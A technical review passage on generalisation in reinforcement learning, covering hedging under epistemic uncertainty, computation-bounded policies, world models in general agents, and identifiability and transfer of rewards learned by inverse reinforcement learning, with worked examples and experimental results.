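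Over a fixed number of episodes, prior training can help much more. It changes the best available upper bound on regret from about $\sqrt{SAHK}$ to about $\sqrt{CK}$, where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions and $C$ is the number of environments that account for nearly all the probability. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 100 steps and 10 likely environments, the bound becomes about 200 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

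When large losses are unacceptable and practice is impossible, Ye and colleagues recommend finding a training environment close to the real one instead of training on a diverse set of environments and hoping that the policy generalises. This only works if someone knows in advance where the policy will be used.

### Why limited training calls for hedging

Ye and colleagues considered policies that choose actions using only the current state and time step. Such a policy can be optimal in a fully observed problem, where the state contains everything relevant. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that this is no longer true when an agent has trained on only some of the situations it will meet.

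In their example, a robot zookeeper has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map. The map always shows where the otters are, so the problem is fully observed. In the training zoos the robot learns to read every map perfectly, so reading maps is the optimal policy there. In new zoos it will misread some maps. If it misreads more than 5%, looking through the windows is better, even though this was the worse choice in every training zoo.

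To make this precise, let $\mathcal{D}$ be everything the agent has seen in training. Many environments $M$ are consistent with it, and $P(M \mid \mathcal{D})$ gives the probability of each. Ghosh and colleagues define a new problem in which each episode begins with a random draw from these environments and the agent doesn't see which one came up. They call this an epistemic POMDP, where POMDP stands for partially observed Markov decision process and "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. If the probabilities are right, a policy's average return in this problem equals its expected return at test time:

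$$J_{\text{epistemic}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid \mathcal{D})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right]$$

The best policy for the new problem is therefore the best one to deploy, and it can look quite different from the best policy for any particular environment. In an example adapted from one of their proofs, an agent can wait, pull a red lever or pull a blue lever. Its training leaves two environments equally likely:

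| Action | Reward in environment A | Reward in environment B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pull the red lever | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Pull the blue lever | −2 | 1 | −0.5 |

Waiting is never optimal in either environment, but it is the best action for an agent without memory, because pulling either lever loses 0.5 on average. No method that picks between the two specialists, or mixes them, would lead the agent to wait.

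An agent that remembers its rewards can do better by pulling the red lever once, seeing whether it gained 1 or lost 2, and using the correct lever from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, the expected return is $-0.5 + 0.9/(1-0.9) = 8.5$, compared with 0 for waiting. If the episode lasts only one step, waiting is still best. So how an agent should hedge depends on whether it will have time to use what it learns.

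Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task similar to ordinary image classification. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its label until it is right or has made 20 guesses, losing 1 point for each wrong guess. They trained a standard algorithm, DQN (deep Q-network), on 10,000 pictures. On a new picture, it either guessed correctly the first time or kept repeating the same wrong guess. Versions that changed their answer after a mistake did better on new pictures, although all the versions scored the same in training.

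A small calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose an agent correctly considers a picture 80% likely to be a shirt and 20% likely to be a coat:

| Rule for guessing | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "shirt" | 4 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" 80% of the time | about 1 |
| Guess at random, "shirt" two-thirds of the time | 0.8 |
| Guess "shirt", then "coat" if that was wrong | 0.2 |

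Ghosh and colleagues proved that an agent without memory does best when it chooses each label with probability proportional to the square root of that label's probability. The square roots of 0.8 and 0.2 are in the ratio two to one, so the agent should follow the two-thirds rule and choose the more likely label two-thirds of the time.

This may help explain why Keshari's miner networks did so much better with sampled actions. But randomness doesn't always help, as the fruitbot scores showed. A maze-solving robot should move decisively in a maze like those it trained on and act randomly only where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a policy that adds the same kind of randomness everywhere can do arbitrarily worse than the policy that hedges best.

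Finding the best hedge exactly is infeasible in all but the simplest problems, so they proposed an approximation called LEEP. It trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels, penalises disagreement between them, and combines them so that any action one of them is likely to take stays possible. On new Procgen levels, LEEP scored higher than PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about the same in bigfish. LEEP has to train and run four networks, whereas PPO needs one.

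### Tasks that defeat every policy below a time limit

A policy can also fail because it doesn't have time to work out the right action. *On the Role of Computation in Reinforcement Learning* (Ghugare, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) treats a policy as a computer program that reads the state as a string of $n$ bits and outputs one of two actions. The program is a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, with a single tape for memory. A policy is $t$-bounded if it always chooses an action within $t(n)$ steps, and $\Pi_t$ is the set of all such policies. The program's length is also limited to $K_{\max}$.

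Their first theorem compares a smaller time budget $g$ with a larger one $t$. The gap between them must be big enough that $g(n)$ becomes negligible next to $t(n)/\log t(n)$ as $n$ grows, written

$$g(n) \in o\!\left(\frac{t(n)}{\log t(n)}\right)$$

Budgets of $n^2$ and $n^3$ steps satisfy this, for example. Then there is a task whose optimal policy $\pi^*$ runs within a constant multiple of $t(n)$ steps, while every policy in $\Pi_g$ has a return that is lower by as much as one likes:

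$$\pi^* \in \Pi_f \ \text{ for some } f \in O(t), \qquad J(\pi) \ll J(\pi^*) \ \text{ for every } \pi \in \Pi_g$$

The second theorem is about generalisation. For the same pair of budgets, there is a task with a set of training problems on which the best $g$-bounded policy does exactly as well as $\pi^*$, so training scores alone cannot distinguish the two. Yet on infinitely many longer problems, the $g$-bounded policy's return is arbitrarily worse.

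Both proofs rely on the time hierarchy theorem, a result from the 1960s that computers can solve more problems when they have more time. The main idea is to build a program $D$ that differs from every fast program on at least some inputs. $D$ receives the text of some program $M$, followed by padding to make the input longer. It runs $M$ on this same input for about $t(n)/\log t(n)$ steps and then gives the opposite answer. If $M$ is $g$-bounded and the padding is long enough, $M$ finishes in time, so its answer on this input differs from $D$'s. Because program length is limited, one amount of padding is enough for every fast program.

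Ghugare and colleagues turn this into a reinforcement learning task with one-step episodes. The state is a random program's text with long padding, and the agent earns 0 if it gives the same answer as $D$ and $-R$ otherwise, so $D$ is the optimal policy. Any $g$-bounded policy fails when the state contains its own text, and increasing $R$ lowers its average return without limit.

In the theorem about generalisation, the agent must answer correctly many times in a row. Each correct answer removes one bit of padding, and a wrong answer ends the episode with no reward. There are finitely many training problems, all with short padding, so a fast policy can store the answers in a table. Longer problems need more correct answers, and on some of them the table doesn't help and the fast policy gets the first answer wrong.

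These are existence proofs, so we can learn little from them about how much computation an ordinary task needs. The failure they guarantee may be extremely rare. A policy draws its own text with a probability of about $1/2^{K_{\max}+1}$, or around one in $10^{301}$ for a limit of only 1,000 bits. The average return is still low because the penalty is enormous. Nobody has shown that walking, driving or carrying parcels has the same structure.

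The theorems also concern how running time grows as the state gets longer, whereas a robot's camera always produces the same number of pixels. They prove that a good slow policy exists, but not that training would find it. They don't cover memory limits either, and Ghugare and colleagues suggest that circuits would model neural networks more closely than Turing machines do. Evidence about ordinary tasks has to come from experiments. In their experiments, policies that computed for longer usually did better on puzzles and simulated robot tasks.

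### A policy for many goals encodes a model of its world

Some researchers have hoped to avoid the effort of learning a model by training policies directly. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals has learned a model anyway. The paper defines a world model as a set of estimates, one for each combination of state, action and possible next state. Each estimate $\hat{p}$ approximates the true probability $p$ that taking the action in that state leads to that next state.

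They assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its dynamics don't change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent sees the full state and chooses its actions deterministically, given its goal and what has happened so far. A goal is a sequence of up to $n$ subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent need not be perfect, but for each goal its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can query the policy can then recover a model from it whose error satisfies

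$$|\hat{p} - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(1-\delta)(n-1)}}$$

In this method, an investigator offers the agent a kind of bet. Suppose a robot's wheels slip 30% of the time on a wet patch. The robot has to turn left or right, then cross the patch 100 times. It succeeds if it turned left and slips at most $k$ times, or if it turned right and slips more than $k$ times. The robot can't control the slips, so it does best by choosing the more likely outcome, and its first turn shows which one it chose. A good robot turns right when $k$ is 10 and left when $k$ is 50. If it switches at around $k = 30$, the investigator can infer that the wheels slip about 30% of the time.

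With $\delta = 0.1$, the formula guarantees an error of at most 0.048 for this goal, which has 201 subgoals, and at most 0.015 for a goal with 2,001. An agent that often fails can also encode an accurate model, as long as it does nearly as well as possible on sufficiently long goals or moderately well on even longer ones. But Richens and colleagues proved that an agent need not encode any information about the transition probabilities to be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its first action.

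They also tried the method on agents that did not meet the proof's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their error shrank as the goals got longer, roughly in line with the formula.

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, objects that two of the assumptions "somewhat weaken the result", because real environments are often only partly observable and many policies act at random. Cifuentes then proves versions of the result without them. For randomised agents, $\delta$ must be below 1/2, because a robot in the wheel example that flips a coin between the two alternatives always has at least half the best possible chance of success, but its choices contain no information about the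 wheels. The guarantee is also weaker, with an error of up to about 0.074 instead of 0.048 for the same 201 subgoals and $\delta = 0.1$. Goyal and Yadav, in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, also extend the result to partly observed environments, assuming that episodes can restart.

Cifuentes also shows that the agent can be somewhat less general. The original theorem assumes competence at every goal up to a given length, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially. Cifuentes shows that competence at goals with just two alternative sequences is enough. Richens and colleagues had made a similar point, since their proof uses only $n$ goals, though each combines a great many sequences.

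As Richens and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem proves that the policy encodes a model but not that the agent uses it to plan. A policy could contain everything needed to predict the wheels' behaviour and still choose each action with little computation, in a single quick pass through a network. To handle long and varied goals, however, the agent must acquire that much information about the dynamics during training.

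The result also covers new goals in a familiar environment, which is less demanding than coping with a new environment. A robot that can reach any point in a warehouse must encode where the shelves block its way, but that part of its model becomes wrong if someone moves a shelf. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. Transition probabilities alone often don't determine which variables cause which. If two warning lights always come on together, the probabilities are the same whichever light triggers the other, and the difference matters only when somebody disconnects one of them.

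## Proofs about when a learned reward carries over to a changed world

Moving a shelf doesn't change the parcel robot's task, so the correct reward function still applies. But inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from demonstrations, and a reward that explains them perfectly can produce the wrong behaviour once the shelf has moved.

### Why demonstrations never fix one reward

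Suppose an expert at a junction usually turns left. The turn may be rewarding in itself, or it may lead to a reward later. We can't tell which by watching the expert, because the choice depends only on the total of immediate and later reward.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much this leaves open. They assumed an expert who gets a small bonus, with weight $\lambda$, for varying their actions. Such an expert takes better actions more often without ruling out the others, so the frequencies reveal how much better one action is than another. With $\lambda = 1$, an expert for whom left is worth 0.9 more than right turns left 71% of the time. (An expert who always takes the best action reveals less, since we learn only which action is best.)

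Let $\pi(a \mid s)$ be the probability that the expert takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $v$ be any function that assigns a number to each state. Cao and colleagues proved that the reward

$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

makes $\pi$ the optimal policy and $v$ its value function. Anyone can therefore invent the values first and then find a reward to match.

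With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent ones, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $n$ numbers remain free. In a warehouse with 1,000 positions and four movements, 1,000 of the 4,000 numbers remain free. More demonstrations wouldn't reduce this number, since the count already assumes the observer knows the policy exactly.

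### Potential shaping and a blocked corridor

Ng, Harada and Russell had described this kind of freedom in 1999. Take any function $\Phi$, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ as follows:

$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

This is potential shaping. The agent gains $\gamma\Phi(s')$ on entering a state and loses $\Phi(s')$ on the next step, which is worth $\gamma\Phi(s')$ when discounted, so the two cancel. Over a whole run only the starting term survives:

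$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

Many algorithms store the shaped reward as a function of state and action. This builds the next state under the old dynamics into each entry, so the shaping terms cancel only while the dynamics stay the same.

Take a corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$. From A, turning left leads to B, which is one step from a goal worth 10. Turning right leads to C, then to D, which is also one step from the goal. After reaching the goal, the agent stays there and earns nothing more. The optimal values are 10 at B and D, 9 at C and 9 at A. Using these values as the potential gives:

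| Move | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A, left to B | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| A, right to C | 0 | 0.9 × 9 − 9 = −0.9 |
| C to D | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 9 = 0 |
| B or D to the goal | 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 |

Under both rewards, turning left is better than going right by 0.9. Now a wall blocks the way from A to B, so an agent that turns left stays at A. Under the learned reward, turning left still earns 0 and going right earns $-0.9$, so an agent that plans perfectly with this reward turns left into the wall forever. Under the true reward, turning left now earns nothing and going right is worth $0.9^2 \times 10 = 8.1$.

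If someone recalculated the shaping for the blocked corridor, each bump would give a reward of $0.9 \times 9 - 9 = -0.9$. Bumping forever would return −9 and going right would return −0.9, so the agent would go right. But the demonstrations contain no bumps, so an algorithm could not learn that penalty from them.

The shaped reward in this example is the advantage function, which measures how much worse each action is than the best one. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a simple version of their algorithm learns an advantage function when it fully succeeds. For the slightly random experts they consider, this function equals the logarithm of the expert's policy. The learned reward then contains the same information as the policy, so it fails in the same way as a copied policy would.

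### Rewards that depend only on the state

Fu and colleagues' solution is to learn a reward that depends on the current state and not on the action. They call a learned reward disentangled if it leads to the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered, and they proved two theorems about such rewards, both for tasks whose true reward depends only on the state:

- If the training dynamics satisfy a condition called decomposability, and an algorithm finds a state-only reward that produces the expert's policy, then that reward is disentangled for all dynamics. It equals the true reward plus a constant.
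- Any reward that is disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only.

Decomposability holds when every state is linked to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, and if X is linked to Y and Y to Z, then X is also linked to Z. In the proof, a state-only reward can include a shaping term only if all the states reachable in one step from a given state have the same potential. Under decomposability, the potential must therefore be the same everywhere, and shaping with a constant potential only adds a constant to the reward.

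The corridor doesn't meet this condition, since only B and C are linked. If the reward of 10 is attached to B and D, the true reward is state-only. A learned reward could add a bonus of 1 for each step that begins at A. Every run in the original corridor passes through A exactly once, so the bonus makes no difference to the expert. After the wall goes up, bumping into it forever is worth $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, while going right is worth only $1 + 8.1 = 9.1$. This state-only reward therefore also fails, even though it fits the demonstrations perfectly. If the expert could also have waited in any state, all the states would be linked, and how often the expert waited at A would show whether there was a bonus there.

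For the second theorem, Fu and colleagues use an example that amounts to a machine with two buttons. Button $a$ leads to a room where the trip back gives a reward of 1, and button $b$ leads to a room where the trip back gives −1. Rewarding the button presses instead, with 1 for $a$ and −1 for $b$, produces the same behaviour. If someone swaps where the buttons lead, an agent with this second reward keeps pressing $a$ and gets −1 from each trip back.

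Their full algorithm, AIRL, learns a state-only reward and a separate shaping term, then discards the shaping term. They prove that it can recover the true reward up to a constant in deterministic environments that meet the condition, and state-only rewards also did better in their experiments with a rearranged maze and a disabled robot. But the guarantee holds only if the true reward is state-only, unlike a penalty for braking hard, which depends on the action. Demonstrations in one environment can't confirm that the true reward is state-only.

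### Watching experts in more than one world

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch people pursue the same goal under different dynamics. Their behaviour in each environment fits a set of possible rewards, and the true reward has to be in every set. Cao and colleagues proved that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward up to a constant. Two experts in the same environment can also be enough if they discount the future differently.

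Their condition for "sufficiently different" was hard to check. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with an equivalent one that a computer can test. The unknowns are the expert's values in each environment, $2|S|$ numbers in all, where $|S|$ is the number of states. Each combination of state and action gives one equation, because the rewards reconstructed from the two environments must agree there. The reward is determined up to a constant if and only if

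$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

Here $T^i_a$ is the table of transition probabilities for action $a$ in environment $i$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and the rank is the number of independent equations. Two warehouses with the same 1,000 positions and four movements give 4,000 equations for 2,000 unknowns, and 1,999 of the equations must be independent.

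Rolland and colleagues proved that no number of experts is enough to fully determine the reward if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything the agent does. Enjoying rain doesn't affect an expert's behaviour, because nothing they do makes rain more likely. For the same reason, the missing information is often harmless. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a weaker condition under which a reward that fits two experts is good enough for a particular third environment.

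### Why almost knowing the expert isn't enough

These results assume that the observer knows each expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) showed that the rank condition can be misleading when the observer has only a finite set of demonstrations.

Their example has two states, 0 and 1, two actions, and a reward of 1 for being in state 1. In one training environment the actions have no effect. In the other, their only effect is that choosing action 0 in state 0 raises the chance of staying there by a small amount $\beta$. The rank condition holds for any $\beta$ above zero. Yet the opposite of the true reward, −1 for being in state 1, fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

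With $\beta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 1$, an expert with the true reward avoids action 0 in state 0 about 50.2% of the time, and an expert with the opposite reward about 49.8%. An observer would need about 200,000 choices to tell them apart reliably. Confusing the two rewards matters in a third environment, where the agent can choose whether to stay in state 1. An agent with the true reward stays about 66% of the time, and one with the opposite reward about 36%.

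Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no rank test with an angle, $\theta_2$, that measures how differently the two environments constrain the reward. If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment with the same states and actions, a policy computed from that reward loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

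where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times worse. The constants can also be enormous. For the usual kind of random expert, the bound includes a factor of $\exp(2R/(\lambda(1-\gamma)))$, where $R$ is the largest reward. With $R = 1$, $\lambda = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, that is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. This is a worst-case limit, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open how much anyone can improve it.

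### Impossibility results for a single world

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) covers rewards learned from demonstrations in only one environment, with no restrictions on the reward. It proves that none of the three standard models of how experts behave can guarantee that a learned reward has the right optimal policies once the dynamics or the discount factor changes, and that only a change of starting position is harmless.

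*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, contrary to expectation, even a small change in an environment's dynamics can have a large effect on whether a learned reward carries over. The paper measures the distance between two rewards by how differently they rank policies, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the dynamics change at all, even in a single state, some pairs of rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well are at distance 1 in the new environment.

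The paper explains this with a slippery grid. An agent that tries to move right lands directly to the right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability 1/3. The other movements slip in the same way. Suppose the reward depends on where the agent lands:

| Landing place | Reward function 1 | Reward function 2 |
|---|---|---|
| directly right | 1 | −1 |
| diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
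| directly left | −1 | 1 |
| diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| directly up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery grid, moving right earns 1 on average and moving left earns −1 under both reward functions, so both produce the same behaviour. On a dry grid, where the agent always lands where it intends to, it moves right under the first function and left under the second.

A change in the discount factor can cause similar trouble. If the reward for one step rises by 90 and the reward for the next falls by 100, the changes cancel when $\gamma = 0.9$. When $\gamma = 0.95$, they leave a loss of 5, which may be enough to make another route look better.

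Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour nonetheless proved that a reward learned from one expert transfers approximately to sufficiently similar dynamics. The results are compatible because they use different measures. The positive theorem limits the return the agent loses, for rewards of limited size that depend only on state and action. Skalse and Abate's distance does not depend on the size of rewards, so a complete reversal counts as 1 even if very little is at stake. For a parcel robot, lost return is usually the more relevant measure, but the impossibility result is a good reason not to assume a reward will transfer just because the new environment looks similar.

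Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can also remove the counterexamples. Fu and colleagues' restriction to rewards that depend only on the state excludes both the slippery-grid pair and the rewired buttons.

Without further demonstrations or restrictions, someone still has to pick a reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, divide existing methods into those that take any reward that fits, those that minimise the worst possible loss, and those that minimise the average loss. In the blocked corridor, suppose the only candidates are the true reward and its shaped version. Taking any reward that fits may leave the agent at the wall. Going right loses at most 0.9 whichever candidate is correct, while bumping into the wall can lose 8.1, so both loss-minimising methods go right.

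Lazzati and Metelli prefer averaging over the candidate rewards to planning for the worst case, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prove that an agent can do this averaging by planning once with a single average reward. However, the resulting policy depends on how one weights the candidates, and treating all rewards within fixed limits as equally likely favours some policies over others.

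### An error that more demonstrations cannot remove

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed guarantee so far. In its setting, a laboratory can easily change the dynamics, for example by altering an object's mass or friction, but each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. The algorithm chooses the dynamics for the expert's next demonstration.

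The algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. A direction is a way of changing the weights, such as raising the reward for being at A. Only some directions affect the expert's behaviour under given dynamics. The algorithm first cycles through all the available dynamics to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it always picks the dynamics expected to reveal the most about directions that are still uncertain.

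After $n$ rounds with $m$ demonstrations each, the return lost in a new environment $P$ is at most

$$\tilde{O}\left(\frac{d_\star d_U}{nm}\right) + O\left(g_\perp(P)\,B_\theta^2\right)$$

The term on the left is inversely proportional to the total number of demonstrations, ignoring logarithms. $d_U$ is the number of independent directions that the training dynamics together reveal, and $d_\star$ is a related number that also reflects how noisy the demonstrations are.

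The term on the right comes from directions that none of the training dynamics reveal. $B_\theta$ limits the size of the reward weights, and $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much the best behaviour in $P$ depends on these directions. The term contains neither $n$ nor $m$. If the left term is 2 and the right term is 0.5 after 100 demonstrations, the left term will fall to about 0.2 after 1,000 and 0.02 after 10,000, while the right term will stay at 0.5.

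A bonus for being at A is a hidden direction in the open corridor, so even a million demonstrations there would reveal nothing about it. A few dozen demonstrations in a corridor with the left side already blocked could reveal it, because an expert with a large bonus would often stay at A. When the training dynamics reveal every direction that matters in $P$, the term on the right is zero.

Choosing the dynamics well speeds up learning but doesn't reveal directions that are hidden in all of them. If only one of 100 available environments is informative, an algorithm that visits them in turn spends 99% of the expert's time on the others. Villin and colleagues' error bound doesn't grow with the number of environments, although the initial cycle gets longer. They have proved this only when the set of states is finite and the expert's degree of randomness is known. If the expert is worse than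 assumed, the error grows in proportion.

### What is left of Ng and Russell's claim

Ng and Russell claimed that the reward is succinct, robust and transferable, and the proofs give no reason to doubt that the true reward is transferable. Cao and colleagues cite a similar argument from economics. Robert Lucas warned in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a forecaster needs to know what people want as well as what they used to do.

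A reward learned from demonstrations in one environment doesn't automatically carry over to another. It may be no more than the policy in another form, and whether it transfers depends on what else we know about the task. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to determine when it is a combination of a few known features, because there are fewer numbers to find.

The claim that a learned reward is robust is harder to defend, because inferring the reward relies on a model of the expert. Skalse and Abate proved that if an algorithm assumes a perfectly optimal expert, no departure from that assumption is safe in general. A model in which experts make more mistakes when the stakes are low tolerates many more errors, but an algorithm that uses it still needs the correct dynamics and the expert's discount factor.

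Learning a reward that transfers takes varied experience, as learning a general policy does, but the potential benefit is greater. Demonstrations in two well-chosen environments can determine a reward for every environment with the same states and actions, whereas Ye and colleagues proved that no amount of training guarantees a near-optimal policy for a new environment that the agent can't access. Their result still applies when the agent has the correct reward, because the agent has to learn the new environment's dynamics and then plan.

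Inferring the reward can also take a lot of computation. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm needs on the order of $K^2/\hat\varepsilon^2$ rounds for $K$ experts, and in each round it trains a policy in every expert's environment. With two experts and $\hat\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 40,000 rounds and 80,000 trained policies, ignoring constants, before computing a policy for the changed world.

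## Experiments that compare copying a policy with replanning from a reward

Experiments can also test Ng and Russell's claim. Researchers give two learners the same kind of demonstrations, change the dynamics and measure how much true reward each one earns. One learner reuses its copied policy unchanged. The other keeps only the reward it inferred, and a planner or training algorithm uses that reward to compute a new policy under the changed dynamics.

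### A moved wall and a disabled robot

Fu and colleagues ran two early tests of this kind. In one, a point moving through a small simulated maze has to reach a goal by going left around a wall during training and right around it in the test. In the other, a four-legged robot called the ant learns to run forwards, and then has to do so with its two front legs shrunken and disabled.

The copied policy came from GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), which trains a policy alongside a second network, the discriminator. The discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the expert's, while the policy learns to make its behaviour harder to distinguish. Once the policy fully succeeds, the discriminator outputs 0.5 for every state and action, so it contains no reusable reward.

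AIRL, Fu and colleagues' own algorithm, avoids this by giving the discriminator a particular form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$$

If $D$ is 0.5 everywhere, $e^f$ equals $\pi$, so $f$ still contains information about the expert when $D$ no longer does. The learned reward is $g$, and $h$ supplies the shaping terms that AIRL discards.

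The scores below are averages over five runs, and higher is better. The rewards in the middle rows both come from AIRL.

| What the agent carries over | Maze with moved wall | Robot with disabled legs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, reused unchanged | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| Learned reward that depends on state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Learned reward that depends only on the state | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

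In the maze, training on the state-only reward closed 98% of the performance gap between the copied policy and a policy trained on the true reward. On the robot, it closed about half. The expert had run sideways on four working legs, while the retrained robot turned to face forwards and crawled with its hind legs, a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations.

In the maze, the reward that could also depend on actions did no better than the copied policy. It led the agent back to the route it had used in training, which was now blocked. On the robot, neither this reward nor the copied policy produced any forward movement.

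Restricting the reward to states doesn't guarantee that replanning will work. GAN-GCL, an older method that evaluates whole runs instead of single steps, scored −41.8 and −43.4 with a state-only reward because it had not learned the original tasks well either. The restriction can also lower performance when the situation stays the same. On a simulated two-legged runner with its normal body, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one.

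The comparison favours the learned rewards in one respect, because the agent with a learned reward was retrained from scratch in the changed maze or the damaged body, while the copied policy had no practice there. The tests therefore show that a good reward is useful for further training, which is a weaker claim than that it improves zero-shot generalisation.

### When an adversarially learned reward transfers

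*Transferable Reward Learning by Dynamics-Agnostic Discriminator Ensemble* (Luo, Cao and Yu, 2022) describes a problem with training a policy again from scratch. The discriminator learns against a policy that keeps improving. By the end of training, that policy behaves much like the expert, and the discriminator may no longer judge unskilled behaviour correctly. A new policy trained from scratch in a new environment starts out unskilled, so the final discriminator may give it the wrong rewards.

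Luo and colleagues therefore build the reward from discriminators saved throughout training. They also encode states and actions to remove as much information about the next state as possible, so that the reward can depend on actions without also depending on the dynamics. In four simulated control tasks with changed dynamics, their rewards matched the true reward more closely than those of earlier adversarial methods, and policies trained on them collected more reward.

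In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) attribute AIRL's reported failures to the training algorithm. They tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC, using one algorithm to learn the reward in the original environment and either the same one or the other to train a policy in the new environment. Their five tests were the two used by Fu and colleagues, two transfers to a more complicated maze, and one transfer to an ant with legs twice as long.

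Learning the reward with PPO and then training the new policy with SAC worked best overall, and nearly matched training on the true reward in all five tests. Using PPO for both also did well in the original maze test. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm was used afterwards. A low score in a transfer test can therefore come from the algorithm that learned the reward or from the one that trained the new policy on it.

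Their explanation is less convincing than their results. They attribute SAC's poor rewards to the correction factors that some algorithms apply when learning from an older policy's experience, which make updates noisier. But the standard version of SAC doesn't use these factors.

Zhang and colleagues also offer a test for when a state-only reward is determined up to a constant. Let $P$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert acts. Their condition is

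$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

They prove that large random environments almost always meet this condition. But the condition can't be sufficient for transfer, because the open corridor from the previous section also meets it. All runs in the corridor end at the goal, which is enough to give $P - I$ the required rank. Yet a bonus for being at A fits every demonstration there and makes the agent walk into the wall once the left side is blocked. The proof assumes, when solving its equations, that the learned and true rewards are already equal, which is nearly the conclusion it is meant to establish.

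The random environments are also unlike most real ones, because any state can lead directly to any other, whereas each cell in a maze leads only to its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues extend the result to environments with a few obstacles, but in their simulations the numbers that guarantee the rank became less clear-cut as the obstacles grew wider.

### A thousand unseen environments

Villin and colleagues compared rewards and policies in small random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. Each training set contained ten deterministic environments. Some learners received 100 demonstrations from one environment, and others received 100 spread across several. The researchers tested every learner on 1,000 new environments where actions had random outcomes, which could not have appeared in training.

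In a "uniformly diverse" training set, a reward learned in any one environment transfers about equally badly to each of the others. In an "arbitrarily diverse" set, some environments are informative about many others and some are isolated. Each score is the largest loss across the 1,000 test environments, multiplied by 100, so lower is better.

| What the learner keeps | Training environments | Loss, uniformly diverse set | Loss, arbitrarily diverse set |
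|---|---|---|---|
| Reward, environments chosen for their information | several | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward, environments taken in turn | several | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One policy trained for robustness (RIME) | several | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| Policy from behavioural cloning | one | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| Reward | one | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Reward from GAIL | one | 26.62 | 96.06 |

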